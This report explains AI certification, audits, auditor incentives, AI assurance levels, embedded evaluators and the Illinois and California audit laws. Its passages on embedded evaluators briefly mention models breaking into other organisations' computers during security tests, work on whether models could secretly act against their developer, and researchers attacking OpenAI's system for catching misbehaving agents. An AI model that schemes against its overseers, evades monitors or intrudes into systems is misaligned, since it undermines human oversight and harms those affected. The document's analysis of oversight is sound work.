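| It never considers that someone might use the model to make weapons | Impact assessment | Yes, if the auditor knows that this misuse is foreseeable |
| It skips a test that its own plan requires | Operation and controls | Yes, if the auditor looks at the records for that test |
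| It releases a model that refused only 900 of the 1,000 requests | Controls and the developer's own release rule | Yes, unless managers formally relax the rule first |
| It sets a release rule that tolerates 50 dangerous answers in 1,000 | Risk criteria | Probably not, because the standard sets no limit |
| It leaves its most capable model outside the management system | Context | Perhaps not, although a buyer could notice this by reading the certificate's scope |

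ISO 14001 had the support of binding law, which ISO/IEC 42001 often lacks. The factories in Potoski and Prakash's study had to obey the Clean Air Act whatever targets they set themselves, and Potoski and Prakash did not claim that ISO 14001 would work as well if the law were weaker. A developer's management system can also help it find and meet its legal duties, but only where the law imposes some. European standards bodies are writing separate standards to support the AI Act.

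### Who holds the AI certificate

No reliable public count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates exists. GlobalSTD's 2024 table covers sixteen management standards but omits ISO/IEC 42001. Known holders include Amazon Web Services, which announced its certificate in November 2024. The AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)* also lists Anthropic, which obtained its certificate in January 2025, IBM's Granite models, the automation company UiPath and Changi Airport in Singapore. An airport that uses AI can hold the same certificate as a company that trains frontier models because each sets its own criteria for its own risks.

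Certifiers describe the certificate in similar terms. Bureau Veritas' *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* offers customers independent verification that they have "established effective processes to govern AI responsibly". A hospital might reasonably prefer a supplier with such processes, but it could not learn from the certificate how often the supplier's model gives dangerous advice.

### Certificates for products and agents

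Other schemes assess a particular AI product. CertifAIEd, from the standards association of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), checks a product against criteria for transparency, accountability, privacy and bias. If a bank wants to know whether its credit-scoring tool treats applicants fairly, CertifAIEd is more relevant than ISO/IEC 42001, which would examine how the bank manages the tool.

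In July 2026, Papakonstantinou and colleagues compared ten ways of governing AI, including laws, benchmarks, company toolkits and certificates. They used public documents to rate each as strong, partial or none on several dimensions. Their ratings show how a management certificate differs from two schemes closer to the product, CertifAIEd and the Digital Trust Label, a Swiss label for consumers.

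| Dimension | ISO/IEC 42001 | IEEE CertifAIEd | Digital Trust Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | None | Partial | Partial |
| Measurement | Partial | Strong | Strong |
| Assurance | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Coverage of the system's life | Strong | Partial | Partial |
| Signal to the market | None | Partial | Strong |
| Credibility | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Legitimacy with those affected | Partial | Partial | Partial |

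Papakonstantinou and colleagues conclude that none of the ten requires evidence that an AI system benefits the people it serves. They want a new certificate that would, so they have a stake in finding this gap. Their ratings also rely heavily on judgement. They rate ISO/IEC 42001's signal to the market as "None", for example, which seems harsh given that companies advertise the certificate to customers. Evidence of benefit would also not prevent frontier risks, since a model that improves thousands of medical diagnoses could still help someone make a weapon.

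AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, such as a customer service agent that can issue refunds, which use software tools to carry out tasks. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up that also arranges insurance for agents, launched it in 2025. The standard combines a review of a company's policies with technical tests of its agent, which testers repeat at least every quarter. The tests cover risks such as data leaks, false answers and attempts to trick the agent into misusing its tools. The standard also addresses misuse for cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction.

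The start-up revises AIUC-1 every quarter, far more often than ISO revises its standards. It can do this because it doesn't need dozens of countries to agree, but outsiders therefore have no vote on the rules. Regular testing suits agents, since an agent that passed in January may behave differently in March if its maker switches to another model. But the certificate covers only the agent. In the hypothetical case, a company could build an agent on the developer's model, add a filter that blocks all 40 dangerous answers, and pass. The developer could still sell the unfiltered model to everyone else.

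## Checking compliance: audits and who pays for them

A certificate is only as reliable as the audit behind it. In most private schemes a separate firm does the audit, but the company being audited chooses and pays that firm. A firm that gives a client a failing result therefore risks losing the client.

### The steps of an audit

Suppose a clothing factory has to follow a labour standard because its largest customer insists on it. The auditor and the factory first agree on the scope, which is the standard, buildings and period the audit covers. The auditor doesn't check a dormitory that the scope leaves out. The factory then has to give the auditor access to the site, the wage records and the workers. Many factories know the date of the visit in advance, so they have time to unlock doors and coach staff.

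An auditor with two days on site can't read every record, so the auditor next takes a sample. If 20 of 1,000 wage records show illegal underpayment and the auditor picks 50 at random, there is a 35% chance that all 50 show no underpayment. The chance is higher if the manager picks them. The auditor compares the sample with the standard and records each breach as a finding, usually graded by seriousness. The factory proposes a correction, such as back pay, and the auditor should later check that the workers received it. Finally, the auditor writes a report, which the customer or the certification body uses to decide whether the factory passes.

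### Why an auditor might pass a bad client

Suppose an auditor finds that a client has failed. If the auditor reports this honestly, there is a 60% chance that the client will switch to another auditor, which would cost the first auditor $2.5 million in future fees. The expected cost of an honest report is $1.5 million. If the auditor passes the client anyway, there is a 10% chance that someone will discover the false report, which would cost the auditor $10 million in damages and lost business. The expected cost of a false pass is $1 million, so an auditor who cares only about money passes the client.

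| Situation | Expected cost of an honest fail | Expected cost of a false pass | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client chooses the auditor, and 10% of false passes come to light | $1.5 million | $1 million | False pass |
| The client chooses the auditor, and 20% come to light | $1.5 million | $2 million | Honest fail |
| Someone else assigns the auditor, and 10% come to light | Close to zero | $1 million | Honest fail |

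Doubling the chance of detection would lead the auditor to report honestly, and in this example the auditor would switch at a 15% chance. Having someone other than the client choose the auditor has the same effect, because the client can no longer punish the auditor for an honest report.

### The Gujarat experiment

For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tried both remedies in a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution and sent a report to the regulator. The scheme looked strict on paper because auditors needed a certificate from the regulator, could lose it for false reports, and could not audit the same plant for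 more than three years in a row.

Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a full set of measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so auditors were presumably skipping some of the measurements and making up the results.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put about half of them under a reformed system and left the rest under the old one. In the reformed system, the researchers assigned auditors at random, so plants could not choose their own. A central fund paid each auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per plant. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically within two weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The more accurate half of the auditors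 earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the researchers also back-checked plants under the old system. The results for dust from boiler chimneys were especially bad. Auditors had reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit, with most just below it, but the back-checks showed that 59% exceeded it. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

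The reformed system cut such false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Audit firms that worked under both systems in the same year reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come merely from attracting more honest people.

Pollution fell too. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at the reformed plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary. For organic waste in water, it was 203 milligrams per litre at some plants, so a fall of 0.21 standard deviations would be about 43 milligrams per litre. The legal limit was 30.) The reduction was clear for water but not for air. It came mostly from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limits barely rose. It was also partly due to a few plants with extreme readings, and fell to 0.11 standard deviations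 when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings.

Duflo and colleagues tested the reforms as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that the bonus mattered, but every auditor in the reformed system became eligible for it at the same time. The regulator's power to punish plants was probably important as well, since a plant would have less reason to clean up if honest reports went to a body without that power. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten.

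Factory inspections provide similar evidence. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at suppliers' factories. Auditors recorded fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also recorded fewer when one of them had audited the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when all its members were men. The study had no back-checks, so the researchers could not compare the reports with the real number of violations. Suppliers that pay for their own audits might, for example, run better factories, but the Gujarat experiment makes it unlikely that this explains the whole difference.

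### Three audits that failed

In September 2012 a fire at Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, killed more than 250 workers, many of them trapped behind barred windows and locked exits. About three weeks earlier, the Italian certification body RINA had certified the factory under SA8000, Social Accountability International's labour standard, after a Pakistani subcontractor carried out the inspection. A Pakistani court later found that arsonists had started the fire, but the workers still had no safe way out. The audit failed in gathering evidence on site, since an inspector who walked through the building could have seen the bars.

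The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone and sold them around the world until French inspectors caught it in 2010. The German certification body TÜV Rheinland had repeatedly approved PIP's quality management system. Its auditors missed the fraud because they announced their visits, which let PIP hide the industrial silicone, and because they examined the management system but did not test the implants. In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that certifiers of medical devices had no duty to make unannounced visits, test products or read business records unless they had evidence that a device might not meet the rules.

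The third case is closest to the auditor's choice in the table. In January 2019 a mining-waste dam collapsed near Brumadinho in Brazil and killed 270 people. The Brazilian subsidiary of another German certifier, TÜV SÜD, had declared the dam stable months before. According to Brazilian prosecutors, its engineers knew that the dam's safety margin was too low but feared losing other work from the owner, the mining company Vale. The prosecutors also allege that Vale had replaced an earlier consultant that was unwilling to sign the stability declaration. TÜV SÜD denies responsibility for the collapse. If the prosecutors are right, the audit failed at the reporting stage, after the auditors had found the problem.

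### Levels of assurance for AI

An AI developer can hide more from an auditor than a textile plant can. The engineering colleges could measure a plant's waste water themselves, but an outsider who sends questions to a model can't tell how the developer trained it or what the model does inside the company. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The scale runs from an audit of one system over a limited period to continuous verification of a whole company.

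| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the audit can establish | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Some non-public information, much of it on the company's word | Mainly the properties of a particular system | A baseline for all frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, with less trust in the company's statements | Risks across the company as well as in its models | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
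| AAL-3 | Access to the full range of relevant systems and processes, with few assumptions | Stronger conclusions about the whole company | Research and early trials, as it is not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough independent evidence to detect deception | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything significant | Research first, then trials |

In the earlier ISO/IEC 42001 example, a developer's model gave usable weapons advice in 40 of 1,000 tests. An AAL-1 auditor might repeat the tests on a model the developer supplies, but would have to trust that customers get the same model. An AAL-2 auditor might also read the records of the release decision and ask staff whether managers had relaxed the rule to let the model pass. An AAL-4 auditor could rule out that the developer had swapped the model or forged the records.

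Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that AAL-1 corresponded to best practice then. They argue that an audit should cover the models a company uses only internally, its computer security and how it makes safety decisions. They also think that findings should expire when the facts behind them change. An auditor might examine a company's governance once a year but need automatic checks to detect changes in its model's behavior from week to week.

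To protect auditors' independence, the paper recommends that auditors disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. It also recommends standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. It says there is an urgent need for ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on their clients, but does not choose one. Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that assess AI companies and could gain from more demand for audits, so some caution is warranted about how much auditing it recommends. However, the paper also admits that the two highest levels do not work yet.

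### From short tests to embedded evaluators

In the simplest outside check, an evaluator gets temporary access to a model before release, tests it and reports how it performs. Developers have gradually let outsiders see more. For example, the non-profit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) reviewed a pilot risk report that Anthropic wrote about its own models in the summer of 2025. Anthropic gave METR unredacted internal documents and written answers to questions, and let it interview key employees (METR, 2025).

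This kind of review still starts from the company's own account. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covers part of a later Anthropic report. That report relied heavily on internal tests and a staff survey, which the public could see only in summary. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave out the details.

For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and could read the models' written reasoning. According to METR (2026), the companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but could not edit its conclusions. A longer visit can also reveal problems that the company has missed. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to catch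 misbehaving agents and had found several new weaknesses.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. The pledges followed incidents in which both companies' models broke into other organisations' computers during security tests. Later that month the main American developers signed a voluntary White House accord that calls for external auditors.

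Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was a poor test of independence. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, published in Tom's Guide, reports that Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture, with which it already ran a joint business group, and that Anthropic would pay for the work. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

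The arrangement with METR is much closer to the pledge. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can demand narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what was redacted.

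METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic has created two lower tiers, and evaluators in the lowest one need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, started in the lowest tier.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared the METR arrangement to the inspectors whom bank regulators station permanently in large banks. But a bank can't choose or dismiss its inspectors. The two arrangements also differ in scale. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Six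 people can still investigate a few questions well, as long as nobody assumes that they have approved everything they don't comment on.

OpenAI has done less. In November 2026 it signed agreements with four evaluators, whose terms the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out:

- Apollo Research, with a team of six for four months, will examine whether models could secretly work against OpenAI and whether its safeguards would notice.
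- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour.
- Transluce will spend six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them.

OpenAI may not redact Apollo's reports merely because a finding is unfavourable. However, Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The evaluators have no access to the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. thezvi welcomes the agreements as a first step but concludes that they fall well short of Altman's promise. None of the four evaluators is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows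 its own safety rules, as an auditor normally would be. By late November, Anthropic had largely kept the pledge with one evaluator, and OpenAI had replaced the pledge with narrower investigations.

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, other employees may now hesitate to tell an evaluator something that is not in the documents.

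METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it free access to their models. It therefore has no audit fees to lose, unlike the auditor in the table. But it can't do most of this work without access, and a developer can decline to renew that access because no law requires it.

### The audit duty in Illinois

Illinois is the first American state to require such audits. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. It applies to developers that have yearly revenue above $500 million and train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028 they must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. They must also hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they comply.

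The auditor has a right to see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents that the developer publishes, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. The auditor's report must describe any significant breaches, assess the developer's internal controls and explain how the auditor reached its conclusions. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

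The developer decides what to redact, on limited grounds such as trade secrets and public safety, and sends the state the redacted version. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the full report. In Gujarat, by contrast, the regulator received the auditors' readings directly.

The developer must explain in its framework how it identifies dangerous capabilities and responds to them, but the Act, like ISO/IEC 42001, lets the developer decide how much danger is acceptable.

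The Act is vague about who may do the audit. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence" and experience employing or hiring experts in frontier model safety. It must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which accountants have but AI auditors are only beginning to develop. The Act does not license auditors or set up a register like the one in California's legislation, so the developer is the first to judge whether an auditor is competent. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the field had roughly a year and a half from the Act's passage to build the expertise needed.

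The rules on independence also leave gaps. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, but the Act does not define the term, so it is unclear whether a commercial partnership like Accenture's with Anthropic would disqualify an auditor. The developer cannot make the fee depend on the result, but it can hire a different auditor the following year. In the earlier example, the auditor would still face a 60% chance of losing the client. The pressure on auditors could be even greater in frontier AI, where they have only a handful of possible clients. But a developer that dismissed a well-known auditor after a bad report would attract attention, and it might struggle to find a competent replacement.

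The Act's penalties are modest. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the maximum as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the state's attorney general can seek them. For the smallest company covered by the Act, $1 million is 0.2% of yearly revenue. The penalty clause in the bill that the Illinois Senate passed applies to developers who fail to have an audit done, but not to auditors who wrongly pass a client. The Act also does not assign anyone to repeat part of an auditor's work, which the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

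## Overseeing the auditors: accreditation and standards for standard-setters

The Illinois law leaves developers to judge whether an auditor is competent, which many companies would struggle to do. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025) finds that companies face so many AI rules and standards that they are unsure whom to hire to check their compliance. In older industries, accreditation bodies help by assessing whether auditors are competent.

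### The layers above a certificate

ISO and the IEC have written a standard for each layer of the system.

| Organisation under review | Reviewer | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Certification body | ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Certification body for management systems | Accreditation body | ISO/IEC 17021-1, plus ISO/IEC 42006 for AI |
| Certification body for products | Accreditation body | ISO/IEC 17065 |
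| Accreditation body | Other accreditation bodies | ISO/IEC 17011 |

ISO/IEC 17021-1 is mainly about impartiality and competence. For example, a certification body may not advise a client on building the management system it then certifies, and someone outside the audit team must decide whether to issue the certificate. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for AI, such as what auditors must know about the technology and how much time an audit needs.

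To check all this, the accreditation body visits the certification body's offices, reads a sample of client files and watches some auditors at work. A team from accreditation bodies in other countries then checks the accreditation body itself, visiting usually every four years in what the industry calls peer evaluation. An accreditation body that passes can join a mutual recognition arrangement, whose members treat one another's accreditations as equivalent. A Japanese hospital can then rely on a certificate from a British certification body without investigating the British system, although it isn't obliged to accept the certificate.

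Until recently, the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) ran these arrangements for certification, and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) ran them for laboratories and inspection. The two merged into the Global Accreditation Cooperation, which began work on 1 January 2026. Accreditation bodies still evaluate each other, and the merger added no independent body to check them.

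Countries also differ in how they organise accreditation. European Union law allows one national accreditation body per country and forbids that body to compete for business. In the United States several private accreditation bodies compete, so a certification body that dislikes a strict accreditor may be able to find another.

### Following one certificate upwards

Schellman, an American certification body, issued Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate months before ISO published ISO/IEC 42006. The ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) accredits Schellman, and foreign accreditation bodies evaluate ANAB. ANAB belongs to the American National Standards Institute, which is also the American member of ISO, so one organisation helps both to write the standards and to oversee the certifiers.

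A hypothetical bad audit shows what such a chain can detect. In the earlier example, a developer's own rule required a model to refuse at least 95% of requests for help with biological weapons. Suppose the developer releases a model that refused only 90%, and the auditor never opens the test records.

The certification body has the best chance of noticing a problem in a client's file, because a colleague of the auditor reviews the file before the certificate goes out. The accreditation body might read 10 of the certification body's 200 client files that year, which gives it a 5% chance of reading this one. The peer evaluators might look at 5 of the accreditation body's 100 certification bodies. Even if they read all 10 files that the accreditation body read for each, they have a 0.25% chance of seeing this file.

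The upper layers are much better at detecting bad habits. If auditors skipped the test records in 40 of 200 files, a random sample of ten files would include at least one of the 40 about 90% of the time. But the reviewer would still have to recognise the problem. If the auditor had falsely written "test records reviewed" in the file, nobody could tell without asking the developer for the records.

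The factory fire in Karachi shows this weakness. RINA, which had certified the factory, held accreditation from a specialist body that Social Accountability International had originally set up. Neither RINA nor its accreditor noticed the barred windows in time. Even if every layer worked perfectly, the AI developer would not learn that refusing 95% of weapons requests is too few, because each layer only checks whether the one below followed its rules.

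### ISEAL and the FSC's own overseer

Accreditation bodies check certifiers, but someone also has to judge the quality of the certification scheme itself. ISEAL, an association of social and environmental standard-setters, tries to do this. Its members include the FSC, Fairtrade International and the Marine Stewardship Council, which runs a certification scheme for fisheries.

ISEAL issued its first code, on standard-setting, in 2004, and later added codes on measuring impact and on assurance, its term for audits and the checks around them. In 2023 it combined the three into a single Code of Good Practice. The code requires a scheme to consult the people its standard affects, make sure its auditors are competent and impartial, and study whether certification achieves its aims. The last requirement goes beyond most accreditation, which doesn't assess whether certified forests, for example,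 are in better condition.

ISEAL has two kinds of members: Community Members, who commit to improving, and Code Compliant members, who have to pass independent evaluations against the code. ISEAL can take away this status or expel a member, but it can't fine a member or rewrite its standard, and shoppers who recognise the FSC's logo have probably never heard of ISEAL. Its power therefore depends on whether buyers, donors and governments care about membership.

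The FSC has a more powerful overseer, Assurance Services International (ASI), which it set up as a subsidiary in 2006 and which now also works for other schemes. ASI accredits the certification bodies that issue FSC certificates. It visits their offices, accompanies their auditors into forests and factories, and can make its own visits to certified companies. If a certification body does poor work, ASI can demand corrections or suspend or withdraw its accreditation. A suspended body can't take on new FSC clients, so it loses that business to competitors.

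A dedicated overseer knows the label better than a national body that accredits certifiers in dozens of industries. But ASI can visit only a small fraction of certified companies. When the FSC had about 24,000 chain-of-custody certificates, even 240 visits a year would have reached only 1% of them. ASI's independence is also open to question, since the FSC owns it and earns fees from certificate holders. The FSC would lose income if ASI suspended a large certification body and many of that body's clients left the scheme.

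### Who writes the rules for the checkers

Allison Loconto and Eve Fouilleux, in *Politics of Private Regulation* (2014), study how ISEAL helped its members define what counts as a credible sustainability standard. This could make the system self-serving, since the schemes that shape the definition also meet it. Other schemes then have to copy them or look less credible. Defenders can argue that governments had not written such a definition, and that organisations with years of experience were best placed to do so. That justifies involving them at the start, but not leaving farmers, workers and rival schemes with little say in later versions.

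Galland (2017) argues in *Big Third-Party Certifiers and the Construction of Transnational Regulation* that a few large certification companies expanded into many industries and countries and became regulators' preferred advisers. According to Galland, they used this position to steer regulators towards rules about management systems, which suit their organisations and networks of foreign subsidiaries. These companies can train auditors in any country to check procedures, but testing products such as breast implants or language models requires specialists and laboratories.

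Galland's argument is a reason for caution about ISO/IEC 42001. If certification companies recommend the standard to governments as proof of safe AI, they are recommending the kind of audit they are best equipped to sell. Regulators still have good reasons to listen to these companies, which know how audits work in practice.

### Regulatory markets

ISEAL and the accreditation bodies judge checkers mostly by their procedures. In *Regulatory Markets* (2026), Hadfield and Clark propose that governments judge them by results, an idea they first published in 2019. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which their proposed system would regulate.

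Some writers argue that AI regulation has a technical deficit and a democratic deficit. The technical deficit is that legislatures and agencies can't turn broad aims into technical requirements fast enough. The democratic deficit arises when they leave this work to standards bodies such as ISO, because private experts then make political choices, such as what counts as unfair discrimination. These writers add that ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems, does not supply the technical detail either.

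In their alternative, a government decides on an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Private regulators, which can be businesses or non-profits, apply for a licence by showing that their methods achieve it. Every car maker must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but can choose which one and switch later. One regulator might write rules and inspect factories, while another might use AI to scan driving data for risky behaviour. The government keeps measuring accidents and can suspend or revoke a regulator's licence if its clients have too many.

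In theory, this solves the auditor's problem in the earlier example. A lenient regulator would attract clients but lose its licence once its results fell short. Regulators would compete on cost and efficiency and have reason to invest in better ways of checking. The model could also work across borders without a treaty, because each country could license the regulators whose results it trusts.

The proposal depends on the government being able to measure the outcome. It can count road accidents, but if a regulator's clients have never caused an epidemic, the government cannot tell whether the regulator is effective or lucky. Hadfield and Clark's example for frontier AI therefore relies on expert judgement. To reduce the risk that models help terrorists make biological weapons, a government would license companies that specialise in red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses.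 A group of experts would decide from each company's methods and tests whether its work justifies "high confidence" that a model is not vulnerable, so in this case the proposal becomes a demanding form of accreditation.

A government could set a numerical target for such tests. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard that requires a model to refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The imaginary developer chose the same 95% for itself. A government target at least takes that choice away from the company, but a score on known questions may be a poor guide to what a determined attacker could get from the model.

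Competition may also be hard to sustain. Hadfield and Clark concede that if only two or three companies develop a certain kind of AI, there may be too few customers to support several regulators. They also admit that private regulators could help clients cheat, and that the model fails without government supervision. They cite two warnings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies had no formal government oversight and were shielded from liability for their mistakes. Before two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, the Federal Aviation Administration had too little money to oversee the checks it had handed over to Boeing. Hadfield and Clark reply that it is easier to supervise five or ten regulators than a thousand companies. This is true of self-driving cars or hiring software, but there are so few frontier developers that there might be as many regulators to supervise as companies.

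### California's register of AI auditors

California adopted part of this idea on 9 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. In CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of the laws, says that industry can't be expected to "grade its own homework". Despite the article's headline, neither law requires a developer to have an audit, according to Mondaq.

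AB 1405, Bauer-Kahan's law, creates a public register of auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a covered audit in California without registering. Covered audits are those that check the internal controls a company needs to comply with state AI law. To register, an auditor describes its services, lists its certifications and submits a standard procedure that refers to recognised standards, such as ISO's. Registration gives customers more information about an auditor, but it doesn't prove that the auditor is good at the work.

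The law is stricter about independence:

- An auditor may not take a job if a financial, business or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity.
- It may not evaluate its own earlier work.
- It may not assign anyone who had significant responsibility for the subject of the audit at the client within the previous 12 months.

If Accenture carried out a covered audit, its joint business group with Anthropic would probably be a problem under the first rule. The rules do not stop an ordinary client from choosing its auditor, paying it and replacing it after a bad report.

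Auditors must keep their reports and evidence for at least ten years so that an investigator can see what they knew. According to the legislative digest hosted by CalMatters, members of the public can report misconduct. The state's Government Operations Agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) cites the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run.

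SB 813, written by Senator Jerry McNerney, adds a voluntary higher tier of auditor, the Independent Verification Organization (IVO). To qualify, an auditor must show the agency that it has expertise in AI risks and in methods for assessing them. Each IVO must report every year on its methods, its governance and any funding that could affect its independence. The agency must also avoid duplicate work, for example by letting companies reuse suitable evidence from an ISO/IEC 42001 audit. McNerney's office adds that working groups will help identify safety standards.

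A developer might pay for an IVO's assessment because it could help in court. If someone sues over harm from a model, SB 813 makes the assessment "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq considers the meaning unclear but thinks courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. An earlier version seems to have offered more, since LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, an unsigned summary, describes a legal presumption that might have protected developers of certified models. Such protection would have attracted more developers but also rewarded them for finding the most lenient certifier. The final wording gives a developer less to gain from a worthless certificate, because a court can still question it.

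California has thus done the reverse of Illinois, which requires audits but keeps no register of auditors.

### What the governor's experts recommended

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom sped up their implementation with *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026). The order requires the agency to publish the criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 and to set up the register by 1 December 2027, about 13 months before the AB 1405 deadline. It also requests advice on stronger measures, including evaluators based inside frontier laboratories and a "kill switch" for dangerous models.

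The agency's recommendations, published in November, would change the laws' voluntary character. Four outside experts, including Hadfield, advised on them. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing while companies train, develop and release their models. The state could also limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI and order a shutdown in an emergency. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that licensed IVOs would turn the state's standards into tests and send regulators their unredacted findings, which the Illinois law does not require.

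The experts also addressed auditors' dependence on their clients. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that they want the state to be able to revoke the licences of IVOs that lack independence or technical skill, and that they asked the state to consider assigning auditors to developers. Rif Saurous of METR had told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories in order to keep working with them. METR already works without fees, so changing who pays would not remove this pressure.

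None of this is law yet, and legislators can't introduce new bills until 7 December. The proposals are closer to regulatory markets than the September laws are, but they differ on who chooses the checker.

| | Regulatory markets | California's laws of September 2026 | California's November proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers use a private checker? | Yes | No | Yes |
| What does the state require of AI models? | It sets the outcomes | The two laws set no safety level | It sets baseline standards |
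| Who chooses the checker? | The developer | The developer | Possibly the state |
| How does the state judge the checker? | By the results it achieves | By its expertise, methods and independence | By its technical ability and independence |
| How can the state punish a poor checker? | It suspends or revokes the licence | It removes the auditor from the register or ends its IVO status | It revokes the licence |

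The Gujarat experiment supports letting the state assign auditors, although assignment was one of several reforms in the experiment. But assignment would weaken the competition that Hadfield and Clark rely on to attract investment, because better auditors would no longer win more clients. The state could partly restore that competition by giving more assignments to auditors whose findings hold up when someone repeats their tests.

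### Who checks the last checker

Each new layer of oversight raises the question of who oversees it. Accreditation bodies avoid an endless chain by checking one another, but this gives each one a reason to be lenient, since its peers will later evaluate it. A state agency can oversee them instead, but given Hadfield and Clark's two warnings, it may lack the money or the will to do the job.

An extra layer of oversight adds the most information when it collects its own evidence. Suppose auditors miss 30% of serious failings. If a second auditor independently examines every company and also misses 30%, the two together miss only 9%. If the second auditor just reads the first one's reports, they may still miss 30%. If it repeats only one audit in twenty, they still miss 29%.

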